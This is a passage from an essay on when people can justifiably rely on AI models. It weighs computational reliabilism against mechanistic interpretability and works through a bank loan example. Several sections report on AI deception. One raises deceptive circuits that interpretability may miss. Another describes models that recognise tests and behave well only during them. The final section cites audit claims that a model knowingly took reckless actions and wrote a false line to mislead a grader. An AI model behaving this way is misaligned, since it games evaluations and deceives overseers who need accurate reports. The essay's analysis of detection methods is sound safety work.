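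An active feature is a good reason to investigate, but an inactive one changes the probability very little. If there is also an even chance that the label is wrong, in which case the feature is active on 5% of reports of either kind, its inactivity lowers the probability only from 10% to 8.3%.

*The Secret Agenda* found that most of the features labelled as deception stayed inactive while models lied in a game. The game may not have involved strategic deception, so we can't use this result to estimate a detection rate.

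### Relying on a model without looking inside

The loan officer may not need an explanation. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, where "true" means roughly "adequate for the purpose at hand". He contrasts this with transparency, which justifies belief in an output by showing how the algorithm reached it.

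Since users cannot observe reliability directly, Durán proposes three kinds of indicator. The first is technical performance, shown by low error rates and tests on new kinds of data. The second is how well the algorithm fits into scientific practice, including whether subject experts helped to design it. The third is scrutiny by the wider community through debate, replication and further experiments. None guarantees reliability, and their importance varies from case to case.

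Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used over 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people without convictions, and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, so the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán argues that the network's output doesn't justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network ignores. Showing which facial measurements led to the verdict would not justify the belief either, since it would only describe the process whose value is in doubt.

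For the manager, this means an explanation can be completely accurate and still leave the output unjustified. If the bank's model refused a loan because of the distance between the applicant's eyes, a perfect circuit diagram would show that it had used a bad reason. Durán acknowledges that a defender of transparency could see this as a success, because the explanation would reveal that the network had ignored everything relevant to crime. I think the two positions are closer than they look, because the diagram reveals the reason, but people need knowledge from outside the model to recognise that it is bad.

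Past reliability may not carry over to new conditions. If the bank tests 1,000 randomly chosen local applications and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate on such applications is below about 0.3%. The test provides almost no evidence about foreign applicants. Durán replies that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not just a track record. He also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. Limiting reliability to a range of cases makes the theory more plausible but harder to apply, because the officer has to know where that range ends.

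A reliable model can also be unfair. If nationality correlated with default in the bank's data, a model that used it might predict defaults well. The officer could then be entitled to rely on its predictions, but the applicant would still have grounds to complain about how it made them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put more weight on what happens inside the model. They compare a model without an explanation to an oracle, which we can believe only for outside reasons such as its past success. They argue that interpretability researchers should instead base belief on the content of the explanation, and so require explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation's steps match the model's activations layer by layer. An explanation that reproduces the model's outputs without matching its activations has only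 behavioural faithfulness.

An explanation of this kind could help the officer in cases the model's track record doesn't cover. If it showed that the model read repayment dates in a format used only by local banks, the officer would know to distrust the model on foreign files before it made any mistakes on them. But the explanation has to be right, and the evidence for that comes largely from testing the methods that produced it, so the officer would be relying on the track record of the interpretability tools instead of the model's.

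### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once hoped the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models. By July 2025, when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him, he saw interpretability as one useful tool among others. The interview's summary suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps.

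Nanda argued that year that interpretability would not reliably find deception in advanced AI. Current tools miss things, and researchers have no correct account of what a model computes to measure their progress against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases. His most important point for the bank is that a researcher who finds no deceptive circuit may have overlooked one, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of the model would be enough. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that something is wrong. He called all this a forecast about research and was not very confident in it.

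Even if researchers ran only the part of the model they understand and discarded the rest, including any deceptive circuit hidden there, they might understand the remaining part less well than they think. A feature's exact activation values may carry extra information that their explanation of the feature leaves out.

Nanda did not recommend abandoning interpretability, since tests of behaviour also have serious weaknesses. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. Combining two imperfect methods can help if they fail in different cases. Suppose a probe misses 40% of deceptive outputs and a behavioural test misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 12% go undetected. If the probe misses everything that the behavioural test misses, 30% go undetected, the same as with the behavioural test alone. Nanda suggested using probes, which take little compute,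 as a first check that triggers more intensive ones.

If the bank combines its circuit analysis with the test of changing only the nationality in each file, it should include faultless files. The model refuses a file with missed repayments whatever the nationality, so on such a file both methods can fail to detect that nationality can also lead to a refusal.

### What developers claim from internal evidence

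Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 claims that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. This only partly explains how the model produced those actions, because a state that represents an action as forbidden could be present without affecting what the model does. The claim does not suggest that the actions were justified, and it is a reason for caution for someone deciding whether to rely on the model.

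The audit of Claude Mythos Preview claimed that the model wrote a false line in a script to mislead a grader. The transcript alone shows that the line was false, so the finding that the model did something wrong holds even if the audit is mistaken about the motive. In the audit of Opus 4.6, by contrast, researchers could check their hypothesis about the Russian replies against the training data.

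Clearing a model with internal evidence is harder. Suppose a developer wrote in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use) that no deception features were active during testing. That statement would cover only some labelled features on some inputs. To support the claim that users can rely on the model, the developer would also have to report how often those features activate on known deception, how the researchers decided which examples were deceptive, and what the behavioural tests found.

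The bank could word its report just as narrowly. It could state that suppressing a feature that responds to missed repayments reversed this refusal, that the feature stayed inactive on foreign files with perfect records, and that the model approved those files. It would also have to list the other routes to a refusal it had looked for and say that it could not rule out any others.
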